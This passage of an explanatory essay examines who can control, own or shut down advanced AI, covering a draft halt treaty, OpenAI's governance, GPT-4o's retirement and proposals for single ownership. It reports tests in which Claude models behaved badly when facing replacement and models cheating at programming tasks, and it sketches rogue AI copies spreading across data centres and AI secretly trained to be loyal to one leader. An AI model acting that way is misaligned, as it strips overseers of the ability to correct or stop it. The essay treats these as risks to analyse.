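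Many people doubt that governments would ever agree. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says a crisis could change this quickly, and suggests starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. MIRI argues that if some countries stayed out, a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could still hold them back. This is plausible while the supply chain stays narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. The draft also permits cyber or military attacks on projects that nothing else will stop, so holding back a determined country could risk war.

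Verification is harder than counting missiles because the same chips can serve a hospital or train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration and want inspectors to have physical access. Tracking shipments needs no new technology, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, but hardware that reports a chip's location does not yet exist even as a working prototype. In MIRI's summary, the treaty's governing council, initially just the United States and China, must unanimously approve surprise inspections. That appears to let either country block an inspection of its own facilities, leaving the other to rely on spying.

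A system that can halt AI everywhere could also be abused, because it would centralise computing, monitor training and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, since it could give between one and ten people control of a superintelligence. They add that shared control and narrow powers would reduce the risk of abuse. A council on which each side has a veto would make it difficult for Washington to use the system against Beijing, but it would give less protection to a researcher whose own government misused the monitoring. Lutnick's letter showed that officials may use a power for purposes its drafters did not plan, so the limits would have to be in national laws as well as in the treaty.

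### Large models and small ones

The strongest reason to think shutdown will stay practical is that the largest models need a lot of scarce hardware to run. The table shows how many H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, are needed just to hold a model's weights. An operator can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, but this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100s needed |
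|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 1,506 GB | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 753 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 377 GB | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 54 GB | 1 |

These are minimums, because a model needs more memory while it works. Running a thousand separate copies of a rogue system the size of GLM-5.2 would take about 10,000 H100s at 8 bits per weight, worth some $300 million at 2025 prices. Most such chips are in data centres whose owners pay for the electricity and would notice if their customers' work slowed down. The system would also have to move hundreds of gigabytes to each new site without attracting attention. Officials looking for it would have a limited number of places to search.

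Compression already weakens this argument. At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 fits on ten H100s, which is below the treaty's limit of 16. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure says four of Nvidia's small Spark desktop computers can run it for this kind of investigation.

Smaller models make it even harder to stop every copy. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip, yet in Palisade's test it matched the success rate of GPT-5.4, which had been released only that March. A search for every copy of a model that size would have to include universities, small businesses and some homes. Such a model may do less damage than the largest systems of its day, and defenders can use those larger systems against it. But small models keep getting more capable, so even if searchers can safely ignore them this year, they may not be able to next year.

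The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. To keep the same protection, the treaty's limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, less than one after three, and a fifth of one after four, which is about as powerful as an ordinary home computer. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, its most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues argue that without this ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which the researchers consider wrong even if it would work.

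## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: who can overrule the owner

A developer can stop a model it hosts without hunting for copies, but someone in the company has to give the order and other people have to carry it out. OpenAI's founders tried to leave the final say to people with no financial interest in the business. They founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Microsoft became the largest backer, committing about $13 billion by 2023, but had no seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

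### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in his leadership. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had led complaints inside the company about Altman's honesty and his handling of AI safety and commercialisation. The board told the public very little of this. Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss him, and the dismissal took effect at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

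Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. They could not vote the directors out, but they could withhold money. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. This gave employees a financial reason to want him back, in addition to any loyalty they felt.

The board stood by its decision on Sunday night and hired another chief executive, Emmett Shear. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so OpenAI employees who followed the two men could have resumed much of their work there.

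On Monday, employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The threats depended on each other. Employees who resign in protest normally risk unemployment, and Nadella's offer removed most of that risk. The offer would have alarmed the board far less if only Altman and Brockman had been likely to accept it.

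The board had the right to dismiss Altman and, at first, the means, but it lacked the ability to withstand the consequences. Control requires all three, and losing one can destroy another. If nearly all the staff had left, the directors would have kept all their legal powers but had almost nobody to carry out their orders, including an order to stop a model.

### Could the board have held out?

One reply is that this was ordinary corporate bargaining, which the directors handled badly. They gave Microsoft almost no warning, had no permanent successor ready and never gave staff a convincing explanation. A board with a documented case might have kept enough employees to survive. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown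 in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if directors tried to stop a model they could show was dangerous.

The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Refusing would have kept Altman out of OpenAI, but the staff would probably have rebuilt their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A determined owner could therefore have won the dispute and still lost control of the technology. OpenAI had adopted its unusual structure to withstand ordinary commercial pressure of this kind, but the board gave way within five days.

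### Who owns OpenAI now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the business would run itself and the nonprofit would become a separate charity. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise the nonprofit's charitable assets. They agreed not to after nearly a year of talks, in return for 20 concessions. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must take its stated public purpose into account. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

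OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at closing. Both of the largest shares have since shrunk.

| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Share in late 2026 | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% | Appoints every director and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23.3% | Can vote to remove directors |
| Staff and other investors | 47% | 54.2% | Can vote to remove directors |

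The Foundation is a minority shareholder, but a special class of stock gives it a strong position on paper. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, staff and other investors cannot reach two-thirds without Microsoft. Even with Microsoft, holders of about 86% of the shares outside the Foundation would have to vote for the removal, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement.

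Microsoft's influence comes mainly from contracts. The agreement announced with the restructuring let Microsoft keep rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including the weights and the code that runs them (Microsoft, 2025). Those rights now cover AGI, which the previous agreement excluded. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Because Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, OpenAI could not be sure of deleting one without Microsoft's help.

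### Who decides on safety

In most business decisions, the company's directors may weigh its mission against shareholders' profits. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), they may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions and halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett calls this a "pretty active role". In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's and the company's boards, presents the arrangement as the industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance.

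The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had delayed others by asking for more information. He recalled no pushback. This is better evidence of control than the legal documents, because the company complied. But OpenAI has not disclosed how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so it is unclear whether the committee would prevail if a halt threatened the company's finances, as Altman's dismissal did.

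The people who would have to insist on such a halt are also not very independent of the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the two boards as virtually identical and the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so in a conflict between the two, most of them would have had to overrule a board they belonged to.

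The attorneys general anticipated this problem. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as the second such director. He is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

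Independent directors still need to know what the company is doing. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members serve part-time. The group campaigned against the restructuring, so it has a reason to look for faults, although it also calls Kolter's testimony encouraging. Its most important question is whether anyone told the committee about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so if someone had told it, it could have questioned the decision to restart the tests in July.

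The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate, because a halt that protected the public could reduce its own wealth. Its shares are worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the financial cost of a delay would then be visible within minutes. The critics want OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after the sale.

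### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to have a court overrule OpenAI's directors. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, then left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused to let him take control. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. A ruling in his favor could also have required OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion.

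Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Fortune, 2026), which will make it harder to overturn.

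Musk said he would appeal against what he called a "calendar technicality". He is right that the verdict did not decide his main accusation, that OpenAI's leaders treated the charity improperly. The jury answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The verdict leaves OpenAI's structure in place.

Musk's early funding of OpenAI gave him no continuing control over it, and the attorneys general got more from the company by negotiating than he did by suing. Like the Commerce Department in its dispute with Anthropic, they had leverage over a company they did not own. California can sue OpenAI if the company breaks their agreement, and the state must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control.

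### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, previously the standard model, from ChatGPT. Customers have no vote at the company, but their protests led it to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI (2026) gives two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes users who had become attached to a model known for trying to please people. OpenAI had treated this trait as a fault in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Making a model more agreeable can therefore make it harder to withdraw, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

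On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*, a weak source, puts that at roughly 800,000 people, but the number depends on how OpenAI counts its users. The percentage understates the remaining demand, because most users had no access to GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model.

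Some users objected again, but this time OpenAI went ahead, which supports the view that a determined owner can prevail. OpenAI had also made the withdrawal less disruptive by giving two weeks' notice and improving the replacements. In August it had done neither adequately, and it had little reason to insist on a decision made mainly to simplify a product.

GPT-4o's return therefore does not show that OpenAI would restore a model it believed to be dangerous. But by the time OpenAI retired the model, several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility and did not mention the lawsuits in its retirement announcement. If a popular model harms a small number of people, those who benefit from it may protest loudly against its removal, while the people it would have harmed next do not know that they were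 at risk.

Attachment also makes a shutdown hard on users in a way that ordinary backup plans do not address. An insurer can switch to any model that processes claims accurately, but someone attached to GPT-4o's manner may not accept any substitute. Some users tried to recreate it themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. A psychologist in the article attributes the difficulty of letting go partly to "feel-good hormones". These users could start from GPT-4o itself, because it remained available to outside programs after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI had not announced that it would delete the weights.

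### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models it used heavily inside the company, for as long as the company exists. It allowed exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-4o contains no comparable commitment.

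Anthropic gave several reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers may want to study old ones. Anthropic also cited uncertainty about whether models have interests of their own, and tests in which Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement. A model that expects its weights to survive might have less reason to resist being replaced. There is little evidence for this, since the shutdown experiments by Palisade and Google DeepMind did not settle whether models act to preserve themselves.

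Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not guarantee that customers can keep using the models. Anthropic did not commit to keeping every old model available, because serving each one takes money and staff. But as long as the weights are preserved, a withdrawn model can be brought back.

Preserving models also means giving up the option to delete them in ordinary cases. For as long as Anthropic keeps its promise, it has to protect every stored copy from theft, including copies of models that may later turn out to have dangerous abilities. The promise is a company policy that future managers could change, and its exception for extreme cases might already allow them to destroy such a model. To use the exception, they would have to decide that the danger was extreme, perhaps years after the people who knew the model best had left.

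## Proposals to place advanced AI under one owner

OpenAI's Foundation oversees one of several AI developers. More ambitious proposals would place all of the most advanced AI under one owner, either a company with shareholders around the world, a government or group of governments, or the public. Each proposal assumes that an owner can hold rights in a model and use them to direct it.

### What the law lets a developer own

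Nobody can own machine learning in general, because it is a set of mathematical methods. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political scientist Furendal (2024) explains that ownership makes sense only for particular things people build with those methods. For example, an inventor can patent a specific system, and OpenAI can treat GPT-4 as its property and license it on terms it chooses.

A developer protects the weights of a hosted model mainly as a trade secret. It can sue an employee or hacker who takes them, provided it has made reasonable efforts to keep them secret. A competitor can still train an equally good model from scratch, and publishing the weights ends the protection. Copyright adds little because it covers the code around a model, and protects only how that code is written, not what it does. Most everyday control comes from contracts in which customers accept limits on how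 they use the model. These contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so they do not bind someone who simply downloads leaked weights.

All these rights restrict other people, but none gives the developer power over what the model does. A proposal for a single owner therefore also has to specify who gives the orders and how they take effect.

### Shares in one company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) would use the most familiar form of joint ownership, a company owned by shareholders. In the single-company version of his model, an American firm called AGI Corp sells shares to anyone, including governments and citizens of rival countries, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The US government could help the firm take a large lead by subsidising it, restricting competitors' access to chips and letting it buy rival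 firms. The government would also promise not to nationalise the firm, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. It would keep the power to regulate the firm, and could halt work on more advanced models until the firm met safety standards.

Bostrom expects shareholders to protect the arrangement. If powerful people in many countries owned shares in the firm, they would have a reason to oppose its seizure, and rival states would lose something by sabotaging it. Company law is also old and well tested, while a new international body could take years to set up.

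Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their share of the profits. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If AGI Corp issued 1,000 million shares of the first class, 100 million of the second and 10 million of the third, holders of the third class would own less than 1% of the shares and cast 83% of the votes. Bostrom would reserve the classes with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, though he hopes votes would still be widely spread.

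He also describes a kill switch for the investors' benefit. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the firm's American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries withholding their messages to stop the data centres. The switch is meant to deter the US government from seizing the firm, but the countries could also use it if they thought a model was dangerous. It would work only if American engineers with physical access to the machines could not bypass it.

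Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than an American state project. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts share ownership worldwide at about 0.90 to 0.92. A state project in which every American had an equal stake would score 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it.

That comparison holds for votes only if they are spread like the money. Anthropic, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows making its stock market debut on 19 November, offers a real example of open investment without open control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes its share classes:

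- The public buys Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1% and no claim on profits. If most of the founders cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, holds a single Class T share that elects a majority of the board.
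- Amazon, Google and other partners hold Class N shares, which almost never carry a vote.

If seven people control 50.1% of the votes and the rest are spread as unequally as shares in general, the Gini coefficient for votes is about 0.95 or 0.96, and most of the advantage over a state project disappears. Anthropic's filing warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

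The host government could also cut foreign shareholders off from the product while leaving their shares alone. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 in an evening. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict sales, but replies that rivals would at least keep their profits and some say in the firm, which they would not have under a purely American project.

### A national or international project

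The usual model for a state project is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Officials would direct the AI research, and the president could replace them or halt it. Voters could remove the president, but only at an election and only if they knew enough to object. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the wartime project existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. A secret AI project could leave a similarly small group in charge of a much more versatile technology.

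Other proposals would share the project among countries. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Member governments would fund and run the project together, and each would have a say in appointing its leaders and in whether to stop it. Bostrom thinks such a project would probably be slow, and hard to protect from spies if its staff came from all over the world. CERN doesn't have this problem with spies because its physicists have little reason to keep their results secret.

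Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite communications network, offers a more businesslike model. Its member countries held shares, and their votes depended roughly on how much they invested in the system and used it. A second chamber gave each country one vote. The United States dominated at first, but other members gained power over time. A joint AI project with this structure would give governments a return on their investment and a reason to stay. However, the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival to Intelsat, and a joint AI project would also have rivals unless countries agreed to ban them, which is close to what MIRI's draft treaty would require.

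### Public ownership

Public ownership can take several forms, and not all of them require a ministry to run the laboratory. Furendal's examples include publicly funded research, prizes for models that anyone may then use, worker cooperatives, state investment funds that buy shares in AI companies, and full nationalisation. He examines four arguments for such measures. A useful test of each is whether taxes or regulation would do as well.

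1. **Everyone supplied the data.** Developers trained their models on writing, pictures and other material that people had put online. Licences could pay an artist such as Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy style image generators often imitated. They would do little for most people, whose individual data is worth almost nothing by itself. Furendal therefore treats the data as a common resource that companies have fenced off, and for which they owe the public compensation. A tax that funded a basic income could pay it without any change of ownership.
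2. **Automation may bankrupt the welfare state.** Governments rely on income tax, and machines pay none. Taxes on capital or land could replace the lost revenue. Furendal thinks ownership has a political advantage here, because people would receive dividends as part-owners and not handouts.
3. **People should have a say in decisions that affect them.** Elected governments can already regulate AI, but the executives who choose what to build have no mandate from voters. Public seats on company boards would give citizens more direct influence.
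4. **Companies may become too powerful to regulate or tax.** If so, neither of the usual remedies would work, and Furendal finds this the most compelling reason to change who owns AI.

Critics of the first argument reply that data is more like a river than a field, because a company that copies the internet leaves it intact for others, just as a hydroelectric plant leaves the water. Furendal answers that the copying happened when data was uniquely cheap, since good human writing is running out and models trained on other models' output may deteriorate. This answer is weaker now that developers have made large gains by training models on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

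The fourth argument withstands this objection but is open to another. Nationalising a dangerously powerful company moves its power to the state, which already has an army and a police force. Furendal acknowledges that a small elite could abuse collective ownership where the state is not democratic. A public investment fund would spread power more widely, but might acquire very little of it. Even if it bought every Class A share in Anthropic, it would have only 49.9% of the vote.

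The proposals leave many details open, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Design | Who gives orders | Who can remove them | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's company | Managers, under a board | Holders of most of the votes | The firm, the host government, or enough countries with keys |
| National project | Officials under the president | The president, whom voters can replace | The president |
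| International project | Managers under a council of members | Member governments | The council, or the host country by force |
| Nationalised company | Managers whom ministers appoint | The elected government | The government |
| Public investment fund | The company's managers | The fund, if it has enough votes | The company, or the state through regulation |

### Could the owner seize power?

Overthrowing a government has so far required help from many people, some of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to them before an army or a ministry adopts those systems. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking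 or weapons design.

OpenAI's board gave way in November 2023 because it needed the staff who were threatening to leave. If AI systems had been able to replace them, the threat would have mattered little, and whoever the systems obeyed would have held power. That could have been the board or, just as easily, the chief executive it had just dismissed.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in his company's AI models. In a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, a post by Simon Lermen, he imagines Sam Altman trying it at OpenAI. Altman would have to replace the safety researchers with people who were both highly skilled and willing to betray everyone else. They would then have to spend months altering every important model without a colleague noticing or telling the government. Alexander compares the plot to a hospital chief executive getting the staff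 to poison unwanted patients. He adds that several of OpenAI's earlier safety teams criticised Altman, left and founded competitors.

Other readers answered that Stalin gained control largely by appointing loyal people, and that a company could collectively turn its AI against the outside world with fewer people objecting. The second point is stronger, because nothing would have to be kept secret inside the company. Alexander also says the plot would work only if OpenAI were so far ahead that all other companies and countries together could not respond. A single official project is meant to have such a lead, so it would remove one of the main obstacles he describes. His case also weakens if AI systems come to do most of the safety research, because fewer people would be able to notice a plot.

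Bostrom thinks his model lowers the risk compared with a state project, because the company and the government could each block the other. This protection would weaken if the two worked closely together, and he expects fast progress might require them to.

The main reason to accept these risks is that a single project could coordinate more easily on safety. A developer with close competitors may be afraid to pause because somebody less careful could take the lead. Bostrom explains that a developer without close competitors could stop at a critical point and give its safety researchers time to work. He does not decide between one company and several. The benefit depends on a long lead, and he calls it a remote possibility that the United States and China would agree to close their own projects. Rivals and outsiders can also expose a developer's mistakes, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but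 a single secretive project might have no such outsider.

### Would a share certificate still count?

Some writers on AI expect today's shares in AI companies to become claims on enormous future wealth, even on whole galaxies. Lermen calls this a failure of imagination. He argues that property rights depend on somebody powerful enough to enforce them. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, but the Spanish were stronger and took it. A chief executive with an overwhelmingly powerful AI that obeyed only him would not step down just because the board showed him a document, and an AI with its own aims would be even less likely to comply.

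Lermen considers two replies. The first is that many powerful AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid fighting, but they could leave humans out of the agreement. The second is that an AI might respect human contracts, but it could still persuade people to sign everything away. *Dos Capital* raises another doubt, which applies even if AI never rebels. People who expect shareholders to keep galaxies sometimes also call for heavy wealth taxes, which would limit property rights.

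Alexander answers that a company could build an AI that follows its specification, the written rules its developer trains it to obey. These would probably require it to serve users, obey the law and defer to a corporate board. If the training worked, the AI would uphold the existing system, including property, because officials of that system had written its instructions. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he is not optimistic that AI will make wealth more equal, since companies would first have to instruct each model to use its own moral judgement.

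The answer depends on training that does not yet work reliably. A reader objected that models cheat at programming tasks despite their rules, and the attack on Hugging Face is a much more serious example. Even a perfectly obedient AI would protect shareholders only if its specification required it to. If the specification required it to obey the board, it would protect the directors, and shareholders would depend on the directors' goodwill. The people who write or approve the specification would therefore have a better claim to control than the shareholders.

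Lermen's argument proves less about the near future. As long as a state can cut off a developer's electricity, chips or bank accounts, its courts can enforce ownership as they do now. Enforcement becomes difficult if an AI becomes stronger than the state, or if the state can no longer act without it. Distance would also make it harder to own a galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years.

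### Can anyone own what nobody can predict?

Roman Yampolskiy, whose argument that people cannot fully control superior AI came up with the off-switch game, thinks the idea of ownership fails too. Yampolskiy, in *Unownability of AI*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. To own something intangible, a person must be able to show control over it.
2. Controlling an intelligent system requires understanding how it decides and predicting what it will do.
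3. People cannot fully explain or predict the decisions of an AI more intelligent than they are.
4. So nobody can own such an AI.

He supports the third step with a short proof. If a less intelligent agent could predict every decision of a more intelligent one, it would be at least as intelligent as that agent, which is a contradiction. But an owner rarely needs to predict every decision. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves, but can predict that it will win and can shut it down at any time.

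The first two steps are also too demanding. People own horses and dogs that they cannot fully predict. Shareholders own companies whose managers, as Furendal notes, hold the real control, and citizens govern states whose officials often surprise them. Accountants define control of an intangible asset more modestly, as the power to gain its benefits and keep others from them. A developer has that power over a hosted model even when the developer doesn't understand the model's answers.

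The comparison with companies only partly answers Yampolskiy. Shareholders can remove a manager because the manager needs a salary, a staff and the protection of the courts. An AI that needed none of these could ignore its owner. The comparison therefore supports ownership mainly for AI systems that remain dependent on people.

Yampolskiy also argues that owners could not prove which model was theirs. A developer can train a watermark into a model, so that certain questions produce telltale answers, but a thief may be able to remove it. The developer can also keep training records that no one else would have, though a thief can blur this evidence by training the model further. Showing that the model learned from the developer's private data is weak evidence when many developers use the same public data. A model that keeps changing its own weights would be even harder to identify. He concludes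 that ownership is difficult or impossible to establish "beyond a reasonable doubt". Courts use that standard for crimes, but in an ordinary property dispute they ask whose claim is more likely to be true, so imperfect evidence may be enough.

His argument could undermine his stated aim of helping to hold developers responsible. If losing control of an AI meant no longer owning it, the least careful developers would have the best excuse for avoiding responsibility. The law has long avoided this problem with dangerous animals by making a tiger's keeper pay for damage the animal does, even if nobody could have predicted it. Legislators could treat AI the same way, whether or not they accept his further suggestion that owning a conscious AI would be slavery, or the proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to let AI systems own property.

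### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

An owner who can control an AI might still choose to let it decide. The leaders of the main AI companies disagreed over this possibility in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, more people will die if humans keep making the decisions.

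Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, said that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them welcome it.

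Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug, which he treated as a separate matter. Axios stood by its report. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

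There was little disagreement about the principle, so Amodei questioned his rivals' motives. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they praise human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei against the slogans. The complaint is partly fair, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more without supervision. Amodei also had commercial reasons to calm the public, as Anthropic's shares had fallen below their opening-day price.

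His distinction between governing and doing tasks is hard to maintain, because much of governing consists of tasks. A minister might let an AI forecast the economy, draft the budget and answer objections to it. The minister would still sign the budget and could lawfully refuse, but might no longer understand it well enough to have a reason for refusing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

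Amodei did name one task he wants people to keep supervising, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. An owner who stopped supervising this work would still legally own the new model, but might not know what the previous model had trained it to do.

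## Personal agents and the risks of many interacting systems

Proposals for a single owner concern the organisation that makes a model, but in early 2026 many people began running their own agents on companies' models. OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to a user's files, email and messaging apps and lets it work unattended. Peter Steinberger wrote it as a weekend project, and it became popular in late January. Moltbook, a discussion site where such agents post, comment and vote while people watch, launched the same month. By the summer, the OpenClaw project counted 4.5 million new agents a week, though many may not have lasted long.

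### Who owned what

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenClaw runs on the user's hardware and keeps the agent's memory there in simple text files. The model usually comes from elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) mention support for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a Meta model, along with a guided set-up for models that run on the user's computer.

| Part | Who owned or controlled it in 2026 | What they could stop |
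|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's code | Steinberger, then a non-profit foundation | Future versions, but no installed copy |
| The model | Its provider, or the user if it ran locally | The user's access to a hosted model |
| Computer, memory files and passwords | The user | The agent itself |
| Moltbook | Its founders, then Meta | Activity on the site |

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. Sam Altman promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenAI is now a major donor to the foundation, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. Neither he nor OpenAI can recall the software, because it has the same MIT licence as GLM-5.2.

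The foundation tells users that "you should be able to own your AI". Users can own the computer, the memory files and any model they have downloaded. But an agent that relies on a hosted model stops working if the provider withdraws that model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

### A switch out of reach

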